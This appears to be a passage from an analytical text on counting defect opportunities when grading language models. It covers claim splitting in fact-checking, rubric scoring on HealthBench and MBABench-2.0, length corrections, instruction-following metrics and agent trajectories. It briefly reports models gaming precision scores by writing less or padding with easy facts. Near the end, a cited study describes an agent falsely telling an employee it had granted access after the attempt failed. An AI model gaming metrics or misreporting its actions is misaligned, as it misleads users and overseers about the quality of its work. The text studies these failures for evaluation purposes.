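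### What small claims lose

Splitting a sentence into small claims helps a grader find the part that is wrong, but it can remove words that the meaning depends on. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith, on a podcast about electric vehicles, argued for government regulation. A splitter might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", and a checker might then find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark the claim false.

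Lost context can also make a claim pass for the wrong reason. If a sentence calls Trump's adviser Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy, a splitter might produce the claim "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building designer named John Miller would support that claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a verdict. They rewrote claims with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and compared the verdicts. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. The short version passed and the full one failed in 6.5% to 8.2% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4.4% to 5.9%. Because these errors partly cancel out, they would move the overall error rate by only one to four percentage points. An average score can therefore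 be nearly right even when about one in eight of the verdicts behind it is wrong.

Splitting also has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state. The California claim contains "California has implemented a ban", which contains "California exists". Nobody needs to check that last claim, but it would count as a pass. Until someone sets a rule for where to stop, "claim" is like Frege's example of "red", which, unlike "syllable", doesn't determine what counts as one unit. Metropolitansky and Larson exclude claim size from their quality measures for this reason, and because earlier studies had not found that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

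A large claim keeps its context, but one error makes the whole claim fail. If VeriScore's claim about France has the wrong year, the correct population figure and the correct exclusion get no credit. Adding precise details to a sentence gives it more ways to fail but can't earn extra passes, so this scheme favours vague writing. TriQua's qualifiers are meant to keep the context without failing the whole claim for one error. The program searches for evidence on the full claim, then scores its parts separately.

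### Repeated facts and human scores

Attaching context to claims creates duplicates. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians. TriQua may turn this into one fact for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. That makes four units for three pieces of information, so TriQua counts the repeated unit once.

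If the club is wrong, removing the duplicate lowers the error rate from 2/4 to 1/3. If one trophy is wrong, removing the duplicate raises the rate from 1/4 to 1/3. Either mistake now produces the same rate, which is consistent with counting a wrong tablet limit stated five times as one defect. But a program that compares only the wording of qualifiers could merge claims that should be counted separately. "In 2026" might be right for France's population and wrong for Germany's, so the two uses are separate defect opportunities.

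Liu and colleagues compared the three schemes with human scores for the 157 ChatGPT biographies, running each scheme with five language models. TriQua's scores were closest to the human ones with every model, and the average gap was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points. The gap was 8.5 to 10.1 points for RefChecker and about 9 for VeriScore. RefChecker ranked the biographies just as well as TriQua, and its rank correlation with the human scores was higher with three of the five models. Scoring each base fact and its qualifiers as one claim widened TriQua's gap by 1 to 1.8 points, and keeping duplicates widened it by 0.3 to 0.6.

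This test can't show which unit is correct, because the human annotators counted atomic facts, which gives an advantage to schemes with small units. If the annotators had graded whole sentences, VeriScore might have come closest.

### The same text with different splitters

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, split 500 biographies from each of 12 language models into claims using seven methods, and scored all the results with the same checker. Four of the methods show the range.

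| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| WiCE | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 31.5% |

Wanner and colleagues designed the Russellian method, which follows Bertrand Russell's idea that the smallest facts each consist of one property of a thing or one relation between things. WiCE uses a prompt that produces larger claims. PredPatt works from a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and a language model then rewrites its output in normal English.

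The six methods that use a language model to split the text gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The finest and coarsest of them both averaged 33.0%, although the finest found more than twice as many claims. The number of unsupported claims per biography doubled, from roughly 14 to 29. On Mangin's circuit board, counting leads as well as components changed the defects per opportunity but not the defects per unit. With text, the number of defects per answer can change while the percentage stays the same, because a finer splitter divides false statements as well as true ones. So a figure such as "14 false claims per answer" may depend on the splitter more than the percentage does.

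PredPatt changed the scores and the ranking. GPT-4 came first under the other six methods but third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. The cause is probably bad splitting, since PredPatt produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The original sentences supported only 86% of its claims, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods.

WiCE stayed close to the original sentences but still reversed the order of one pair of models. InstructGPT beat Alpaca 65B by 0.4 points under WiCE, whereas Alpaca led by 3.3 points under FActScore's own splitting. The change may be partly due to FActScore's penalty for short answers, since WiCE produced only about eleven claims for each of Alpaca's biographies. Alpaca led again, by 47.0% to 43.6%, when Wanner and colleagues scored only the claims that were supported by their source sentences. The choice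 between reasonable splitters can therefore change the order of models that are a few points apart, though models with larger gaps mostly kept their order.

Metropolitansky and Larson found a wider range in the number of claims. From the same 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, VeriScore extracted 7,475 claims, their own method Claimify 12,533, SAFE 24,185 and another system, DnD, 29,036. Most of the gap comes from deciding which sentences contain anything to check. VeriScore found claims in 40% of sentences and DnD in 97%, while human annotators judged that 63% of the sentences in the final sample had one. In the sentences where they found claims, VeriScore averaged 2.9 per sentence and DnD 4.6.

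If VeriScore's and DnD's lists both contained the same 1,000 false claims, the error rates would be 13.4% and 3.4%. The real difference is probably smaller, because DnD would also split some of the false claims. VeriScore's short list also missed 44% of the checkable information, by Metropolitansky and Larson's measure. Nobody inspected those opportunities, so they count as neither passes nor failures. Claimify is designed to leave out any sentence that remains ambiguous in context, so ambiguous writing isn't counted.

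People don't agree completely on the count either. In their first practice round, the human annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 just on whether a sentence contained a factual claim. They reached 0.72 after discussing their disagreements. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT each split 277 sentences into claims and got different counts for 66 of them. ChatGPT found more claims in 48 of these and fewer in 18.

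A splitter can even correct errors in the text. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty with a false birth date. If the splitter writes the right date, the claim passes and the biography gets credit for a date it doesn't contain. This seems to be rare with a good splitter. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text.

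Huang proposes measuring whether a list of claims covers the whole text, stays faithful to it and avoids overlap. These checks are useful but don't settle how small a claim should be. The overlap measure groups claims that imply one another and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is log *n* for *n* distinct claims. It therefore rises whenever a splitter finds more distinct claims. Wanner and colleagues' quality measure counts the claims that the original sentence supports, so it also gives higher scores for smaller units.

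### Whether splitting makes the checker more accurate

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting text into smaller claims, which is meant to make checking easier, helps some checkers and hurts others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported items. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of MiniCheck, a stronger one, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

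They explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(whole) and *A*(part) be the checker's accuracy on the whole text and on a simpler part of it, *e* the chance that a single search brings back misleading evidence, and *E* the combined error from splitting the text and searching many times. Splitting helps if

*A*(part) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 75% on parts improves overall, from 57% to 64%. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 85% to 90% gets worse overall, from 81% to 77%. The formula is a simplification, and Hu and colleagues did not measure *e* and *E* separately, but another of their experiments fits the formula. They combined one to nine single-sentence claims into a text and told a model to split it into a fixed number of parts. With one claim, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without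 splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. With nine claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to a peak of 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Poor splits cause part of the loss. Given a passage about the Su-57 fighter aircraft, FActScore's method produces eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the performance is a factor in. VeriScore's method produces five and leaves out the sentence about those factors. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such faults and redo the split, accuracy with FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on one set of ChatGPT answers.

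Other researchers have also had mixed results from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave specialised checkers no consistent gain, at two to four times the cost. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence, and can make results worse when every part gets the evidence for the whole claim. Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims without splitting them gave the best overall accuracy, ahead of TriQua and both of its rivals.

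One response is to split outputs into claims of the size the checker handles best. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) shows that checkers don't work best on claims of the size that FActScore's method produces, and trains a splitter to find a better size. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a later system of this kind that improved fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points. This approach makes sense for catching falsehoods, but it has a drawback for reporting a defect rate, because replacing the checker changes the claim size and therefore the denominator.

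### Short answers and easy facts

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that are correct, so a model can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that claims near the end of a biography were correct less often than those near the beginning, so a model could raise its score by stopping early.

A model can also score higher on precision while making more unsupported claims. In Wanner and colleagues' experiment, using FActScore's method of splitting text into claims, GPT-4 scored 55.9% and ChatGPT 52.2%. But GPT-4 made 57.9 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 33.0, so roughly 25 of GPT-4's claims were unsupported, compared with 16 of ChatGPT's.

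SAFE's designers added a measure of recall to penalise short answers. Recall normally means the share of all the relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts about a person or a war. They therefore set a target of *K* supported facts. In the notation of Marinescu and colleagues, simplified slightly, an answer with *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, has

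Precision = *S* / *n*

Recall at *K* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with a score of zero if nothing is supported. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, this simplifies to 2*S* / (*n* + *K*). An answer with five claims, all true, has perfect precision but scores only 10/37, or 0.27, against a target of 32.

The objection is that *K* is arbitrary, and it can decide which answer wins:

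| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@22 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 22 | 20 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Longer answer | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Marinescu and colleagues use both targets in their evaluations, 32 for biographies and 22 for history questions from Reddit, where the answers average 31 and 22 claims. Setting *K* near the average is convenient, but it treats the usual number of claims as the right number. It also makes *K* depend on the splitter, because a splitter that finds twice as many claims in every answer makes the same target much easier to reach.

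F1@*K* doesn't discourage padding. With *K* set to 32, the paracetamol leaflet with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.38, and adding the thirty safe statements would raise its score to 0.97. Once an answer has *K* supported facts, its recall can't rise, but more easy facts still improve its precision.

An evaluator could instead list the facts that a good answer should contain, as the VeriFact system (2025) does, so that omissions lower recall and trivia does not raise it. But someone has to choose the list, and Liu and colleagues consider both *K* and reference lists too subjective. They report only precision for TriQua, which leaves in place the incentive to write less.

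*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades citations to video and audio without a target. It multiplies the quality of a model's citations by the share of its checkable sentences that have a citation. This lowers the score of a model that cites only its safest sentences. A model can still score well with a very short answer, because the share is calculated only from the sentences it wrote.

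### Sentences, entities and marked spans

Sentences are much easier to count consistently than claims, and *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) returns to them as the unit. Its program discards sentences with nothing to check, such as opinions and instructions. In each remaining sentence, it finds the pairs of entities that the sentence links and draws them as a network. If the network is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, a language model checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise the model checks each link separately, and the sentence fails if any link is refuted. If the model refutes none but can't settle some, the program turns the unsettled links into small claims and searches again.

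This lets the program check a complicated sentence in parts but still count it as one opportunity. Wang and colleagues report that this method had the best average results among the systems they compared, across five language models. But a sentence with one wrong detail out of five counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. A model can also change the count by joining or splitting sentences. If it joined the two sentences about France with "and", one wrong year would give an error rate of 100% instead of 50%.

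Entities, such as people, places and organisations, are also fairly easy to find, but counting them as opportunities covers only one kind of defect, a name that shouldn't be there. Min and colleagues mention an earlier method that checks whether the names in a text appear in an article on the same topic. This can catch an invented name, but it misses false relations between real ones. One error in their study was the statement that the politician William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II. Wikipedia's text mentions James II as the grandfather of an earlier Waldegrave, the first Earl, so both names would pass the check.

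When a grader highlights the stretches of text that are wrong, an editor can see exactly what to fix. As with the translation errors, these marked spans give the number of errors but not the number of opportunities for error. TriQua gets the second number from a list of claims, then matches the marked words to the units on that list. The matching is literal, so if the checker marks "1998" as wrong and that year appears in both a base fact and its qualifier, both units fail, even if only one of the dates was false.

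## Counting rubric criteria and instructions

A rubric is a list of requirements that an evaluator writes for a task before grading any answers. Each requirement, or criterion, counts as one defect opportunity. The count no longer depends on how a program splits the text or how much a model writes, and omitting something the rubric requires counts as a defect. However, this method misses faults that the evaluator didn't foresee.

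### One answer on HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers with rubrics. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version, lists 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Doctors wrote the criteria, each worth up to 10 points if it describes something a good answer should do, or as low as −10 if it describes something the answer shouldn't do. A language model decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it.

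In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. The user's patient has haemophilia, a disorder that keeps blood from clotting properly. The patient is bleeding into a joint, clotting factor hasn't stopped the bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure is falling.

| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
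|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3. HealthBench divides this by the positive points available (10 + 7 + 8 = 25), so the answer scores −12%.

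Implementations treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues' published procedure counts any answer below zero as zero. The Inspect Evals version lets single answers stay negative and applies a floor of zero only to the final average. If one answer scored −12% and another 68%, the average would be 34% with the first method and 28% with the second. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores, on the grounds that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications is misleading, not just unhelpful.

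The answer lost most of its points by omitting one sentence. If it had opened by telling the user to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17/25 (68%) instead of −12%. If the same advice had come in the tenth sentence, it would have scored 7/25 (28%). An editor could therefore fix the second criterion and leave the first one failing, so they are separate opportunities under the test used for the paracetamol leaflet. But the criteria are nested, because leaving the advice out always fails both. A plain count gives three defects in four opportunities, although two additions would repair the answer.

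### Faults that nobody listed

An answer to the same question could advise getting help at once, recommend fluids, give the right dose of clotting factor, and then suggest aspirin for the pain. It would score 100% on these four criteria, even though aspirin makes bleeding worse.

Some rubrics include a catch-all criterion. The sample item in the Inspect Evals guide, about a woman afraid of starting insulin, deducts eight points if the answer "fabricates additional clinical information". This covers fabrications that no doctor could have listed in advance, but it is still a single opportunity, so ten fabrications lose the same eight points as one. Counting the false statements in an answer still requires checking its claims.

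Researchers can more easily measure how much a rubric misses when the output is computer code, because they can compare the rubric with tests. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, had a language model study a software project and write a rubric for fixing a specific fault. A second model graded proposed fixes against the rubric without running them. Gerek and colleagues treat the rubric as a sample of all the requirements that the task implies, which nobody ever lists in full.

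Of 3,606 fixes that failed the project's tests, 645 (17.9%) scored at least as high on the rubrics as the average fix that passed. Some of these had faults that show up only when the code runs, and others failed because the tests were faulty. Good work also lost marks. The 500 fixes that the projects had adopted averaged 81%, only 59 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 50%. Some criteria probably went beyond what the task required, though the adopted fixes may also have had shortcomings, and the judge may have made mistakes.

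The length of these rubrics came from a formula. If the adopted fix changed *L* lines of code, the model aimed for

*N* = 8 + *L*/12

criteria, rounded to a whole number and capped at 60. A seven-line fix gets 9 and a 120-line fix gets 18. Nothing about software requires an 8 or a 12 in that formula, but the choice seems to matter little for ranking. On 44 tasks from one project, Gerek and colleagues tried three rules that produced averages of 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria. The chance that a passing fix outscored a failing one for the same task was 75% with all three.

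### Three criteria for one warning

A list can also contain the same requirement several times. Suppose each of the pharmacist's three requirements for the paracetamol leaflet is worth one point, and another evaluator replaces the warning about other products with three criteria:

- The leaflet warns against other products that contain paracetamol.
- The leaflet tells patients not to combine the tablets with other paracetamol medicines.
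- The leaflet mentions the risk of doubling up on paracetamol.

One good sentence satisfies all three, and leaving it out fails all three.

| | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|
| States the daily limit | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | Yes | No |
| Warns about other products | No | Yes |
| Score with three criteria | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Score with five criteria | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% |

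The warning now counts three times as much as the daily limit, its share of the total rises from 33% to 60%, and the order of the leaflets reverses. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a similar example. An answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative answer because the second answer's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

The usual remedy for double counting is a rule for the people who write the rubric. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires each factual claim or cultural property to appear in exactly one criterion, so that graders don't penalise one error twice. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead allows criteria to overlap. It has language models in several roles write criteria for the same task, and deletes only exact duplicates. The paper argues that similar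 criteria from several roles may show that a requirement is important, and that a model merging them could introduce its own bias.

When several criteria repeat the same requirement, the repetition may well be evidence that the requirement is important. An evaluator who believes this can merge them into one criterion worth more points, which lets readers see the decision. If the near-duplicates stay separate, the requirement's weight depends on how many ways the writers phrased it.

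### Criteria that don't apply

One list can serve many tasks if some of its criteria are conditional. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a test that uses a list of 129 criteria to grade 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial workbook from scratch. Of these criteria, 93 apply to every task. The other 36 apply only where the workbook needs a certain feature, such as several scenarios or a fiscal year that differs from the calendar year. Each task has 105 to 126 criteria.

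Before grading begins, the task's author decides which criteria apply, regardless of what any agent produced. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the criteria on scenarios by building only one scenario.

Counting inapplicable criteria as passes would understate every agent's defect rate. With ten violations on a task where 105 criteria apply, the defect rate is 9.5%, but dividing by all 129 criteria would lower it to 7.8%. The 24 extra passes would come from criteria that were never tested, like the ten requirements that the stationery printer never checked.

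MBABench-2.0 drops the inapplicable criterion instead and shares out its part of the score within its category. The category for assumptions, for example, always carries 7% of the total. One of its seven criteria requires a single labelled date to drive the whole timeline. Going by the importance that the experts assigned, this criterion has 5 of the category's 11.9 units of weight:

5 / 11.9 × 7% = 2.94% of the total score

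Another criterion, with one unit, requires names for the cells that hold key assumptions. In a small workbook with nothing worth naming, it drops out:

5 / 10.9 × 7% = 3.21%

The same missing date therefore lowers the score slightly more in the smaller task. The difference is trivial here, but it grows if many criteria drop out of one category.

Giving each category a fixed share of the score also limits the effect of splitting criteria. An evaluator who split a formatting criterion into three would take weight only from other formatting criteria. Formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5% of the score, while accuracy has 3 criteria and 19%. If every criterion counted equally, formatting would make up 28% of the score and accuracy about 2%.

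### Correcting for length

On a HealthBench rubric, a longer answer has more chances to meet the positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by covering everything that might be on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models released that August, therefore gives scores that OpenAI has adjusted for length. To find out how much length is worth, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line:

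Adjusted score = unadjusted score − *b* × (characters − 2,000) / 500

On the main HealthBench test, *b* is 2.99 points per 500 characters. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters and 52.1 points, so its adjusted score is 52.1 + 2.99 × 486/500, or 55.0. The older GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1,922 characters, and its score rises from 50.9 to 51.4. The correction increases Sol's lead from 1.2 points to 3.6, so it accounts for two-thirds of the adjusted lead.

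The system card covers four versions of the test. The table shows how far both new models, Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, lead GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Test | *b* | Sol, unadjusted | Sol, adjusted | Luna, unadjusted | Luna, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | +5.8 | +8.5 | +3.6 | +5.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
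| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | +15.9 | +15.6 | +6.1 | +5.7 |

On the main test, Luna is slightly behind GPT-5.5 Instant before the correction and ahead afterwards. OpenAI writes that Luna improved on every evaluation, but this is true only of the adjusted scores.

The correction assumes that the effect of length is the same for every model and every question, and that none of it reflects better answers. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model told to write more will add some useful content as well as some padding, and the line measures the two together. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about its own correction. It measures the effect of length by prompting two models for concise, default and detailed answers, applies the result to ten models, and presents the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis.

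*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But a group of writers who averaged about 520 characters scored no better overall than a group who averaged about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). Longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more of the rubric, so a length correction based on that correlation would have removed credit for completeness. OpenAI's method avoids part of this problem by varying the verbosity of the same model instead of comparing answers that happen to differ in length.

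Whether the length correction penalises needed detail depends on the rubric. In the haemophilia case, a 100-character sentence about fluids earns 7 of 25 points, or 28% of the score, and the correction deducts less than one point for it at the rate for HealthBench Hard. Detail that the doctors listed is nearly always worth including. A useful warning of the same length that they didn't think of gets the same deduction and earns nothing, just as padding would.

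The bonus for short answers is harder to defend. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty reply 12 points on HealthBench. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional. The system's answers of under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, which the paper attributes to missing content that the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The short answers may have been to different questions, so these averages don't isolate the effect of length, but they don't support a straight-line fit either.

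The adjustment is reasonable for deciding which of two models gives better answers for their length, but it doesn't produce a success rate. Sol earned 52.1% of the available points, and its adjusted score of 55.0 is not a percentage of those points. Readers also need to know whether a developer's figure is adjusted. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (NAVER's KMed Team, 2026) reports an unadjusted 51.48 on HealthBench Hard, the highest score among the models it compares. That score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's adjusted 31.4 for Sol on the same test.

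### Instructions and prompts

An instruction in a prompt works like a criterion that the model can read. In HealthBench, the model doesn't see the criterion that the call for help must come in the first two sentences. MBABench-2.0 also hides its rubric, but it gives every agent a set of house standards so that agents don't lose points for, say, showing costs as negative numbers when the graders expected positive ones.

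IFEval, which researchers at Google published in 2023, made instruction following easy to grade by using only instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. Many of its prompts contain more than one instruction. It reports instruction-level accuracy, the share of all instructions that the model obeyed, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts where the model obeyed every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy treats each instruction as a defect opportunity, while prompt-level accuracy treats each response as a unit and measures the share of units with no defects.

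Counting failed prompts and counting broken instructions can rank models differently. Suppose a test has 100 prompts with three instructions each. Model A breaks one instruction in each of 30 prompts, while model B breaks all three in 15. Model B fails half as many prompts as model A but breaks more instructions, 45 compared with 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions broken | 30 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
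| Instruction-level accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Prompts with a broken instruction | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Prompt-level accuracy | 70% | 85% |

A needs fewer repairs if someone fixes the outputs by hand, but someone who has to discard any faulty output would prefer B.

When prompts have different numbers of instructions, the instruction-level figure also depends on whether the evaluator pools all the instructions or averages the prompts' scores. Suppose a model obeys the only instruction in one prompt and one of five in another. Pooling gives 2/6, or 33%, while averaging gives 60%. HealthBench averages, so each conversation has the same weight however many criteria it has, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, do the same with 100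 research tasks that have between 16 and 77 criteria. If all criteria carried the same points, one in the shortest rubric would count nearly five times as much as one in the longest.

On MBABench-2.0, current agents can score high on the criteria while passing few tasks. Claude Code, running the model Fable 5.1 at its highest reasoning effort, averaged 90.1 out of 100 on the weighted share of criteria met, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. The scores are high partly because some criteria are easy. Returning the input workbook unchanged would earn around 50 points.

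Poeltl and colleagues allow a passing workbook between one and three violations at each of four levels of importance, because their automatic judge wrongly reports a violation in 1.82% of the cases where a criterion is met. The judge checks 109 of the criteria, so it would report about two false violations in a perfect workbook. If these errors are independent, only 0.9818^109, or about 13%, of perfect workbooks would pass a rule that allowed no violations. The actual rule passes 94.6% of them, but it also passes some workbooks with real faults, so the 16% is an upper bound.

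The final calculations have no such tolerance and count as one criterion. One task asks for 130 numbers, and an agent that gets one wrong fails the criterion and loses 10.36% of the score, the same as if it got all 130 wrong. Seven agents misread one of those questions and gave a balance of 933.6 million instead of a cash flow of 26.4 million. The only agent that got all 130 right still failed the task, because its workbook broke when key inputs changed and its dates were hard to alter.

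### Would someone else write the same list?

Experts readily accept each other's criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, they agreed 93.9% of the time on whether the rubrics were valid. But a reviewer who approves a list of criteria might have written a different list.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares rubrics that clinicians wrote independently for the same case. The researchers used each rubric to rank the same ten AI-generated clinical notes, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. In the later experiments, the median tau between two clinicians' rubrics was only 0.38 to 0.43. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that two rubrics agree on which note is better in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rubrics written by a language model agreed slightly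 better with the clinicians' rubrics, at 0.42 to 0.46. The notes were closer in quality by then, so small differences between rubrics could easily change the ranking.

Models also miss many of the criteria that experts write. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with expert ones for 1,500 tasks from HealthBench and another benchmark, and found that the models' lists covered 41% to 57% of the experts' criteria. Part of that range comes from deciding what counts as a match. For the same method of writing rubrics, one judge found 52% coverage and another found 42%. In *RubricBench* (2026), human experts and a model agreed on 79% of such decisions. The models' lists also contained valid criteria that the experts' lists lacked, so low coverage doesn't always mean a worse rubric.

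Even a single model writes different rubrics for the same task. Gerek and colleagues had one model write three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks. A fix's score differed by about 11 percentage points on average from one rubric to another, and scores varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with the same rubric. Tau was about 0.74 between rubrics and 0.96 between repeated gradings. Averages over many tasks varied much less. A passing fix outscored a failing one for the same task 82% to 84% of the time, depending on the set of rubrics. Gerek and colleagues conclude that raw scores are comparable only between fixes graded with the same rubric.

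## Counting steps, messages and tasks in agent work

An agent's software usually keeps a full record of each job, called a trajectory, which includes the agent's messages, its tool use and the results. A grader can count defects in a trajectory in several ways, and the totals can differ widely even for one short job.

### One trip, four counts

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference on 4 May and to email the itinerary to the host, Ana Costa. The invitation gives the date as 04/05. At step 4 the agent reads this as 5 April. It works with the wrong date for the next 12 steps and books a flight and room for April. At step 11 it emails the April itinerary to Ana Castro, a customer. At step 17 it compares the hotel confirmation with the conference programme, finds the date mistake and moves both bookings to May at no charge. It then emails the correct itinerary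 to Ana Costa and finishes at step 20.

| What the grader counts | Defects | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 13 of 20 | How much of the work was wrong? |
| Root causes | 2 | What does the developer need to fix? |
| Lasting effects | 1 | What does someone need to clean up? |
| Failed tasks | 0 or 1 of 1 | Did the employee get what they asked for? |

The 13 faulty steps are step 4 and the 12 that relied on it. A grader who judged each step by what the agent knew at the time would fault only steps 4 and 11, or 2 of 20. The root causes are the misread date and the wrong address. They are separate because reading the date correctly would not have prevented the wrong address. The April bookings are gone, but the customer still has the email. The task passes if the checker looks only at the bookings and the host's inbox, and fails if it also looks for emails to anyone else.

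Root causes have no obvious denominator, since nobody can list all the mistakes an agent might have made. Lasting effects can have one if the grader counts the changes the task required plus any unrequested changes the agent made, just as a hospital ward can count ordered doses plus any unordered doses given. The task required three changes (a flight, a room and an email to the host), and the agent made one more that nobody requested, so there was one defect in four opportunities. An agent can't easily improve this rate by making extra changes, because most of them would be errors.

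In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) check lasting effects in 507 simulated office tasks by comparing the final database with the one each task should produce. In one trial (a single run of an agent on a task), an employee needed higher-level access to a program. The agent's attempt to grant it returned an error, but the agent told the employee it had updated the access. The database lacked both the new access and a required support ticket, so one unrepaired error had left two changes missing.

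Of 79,853 failed trials, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had changed something in the database. Of these failed trials, whatever their ending, 43% had an unintended change or record, and 25% lacked a required one. A grader who read only the closing messages would have missed many of these errors.

### Why steps make poor opportunities

The number of steps in a job depends partly on software. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the program that turns the model's text into actions and returns the results. One scaffold may let the model run three searches in one step, while another needs three steps. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) points out that how the log divides up the work also depends on the recording tools.

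*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that mistook nightly room prices for the price of a two-night stay. The agent made this mistake in a single output, which recorded several places to stay and so takes up steps 73 to 77 of the log. A grader could count one faulty output or five faulty steps.

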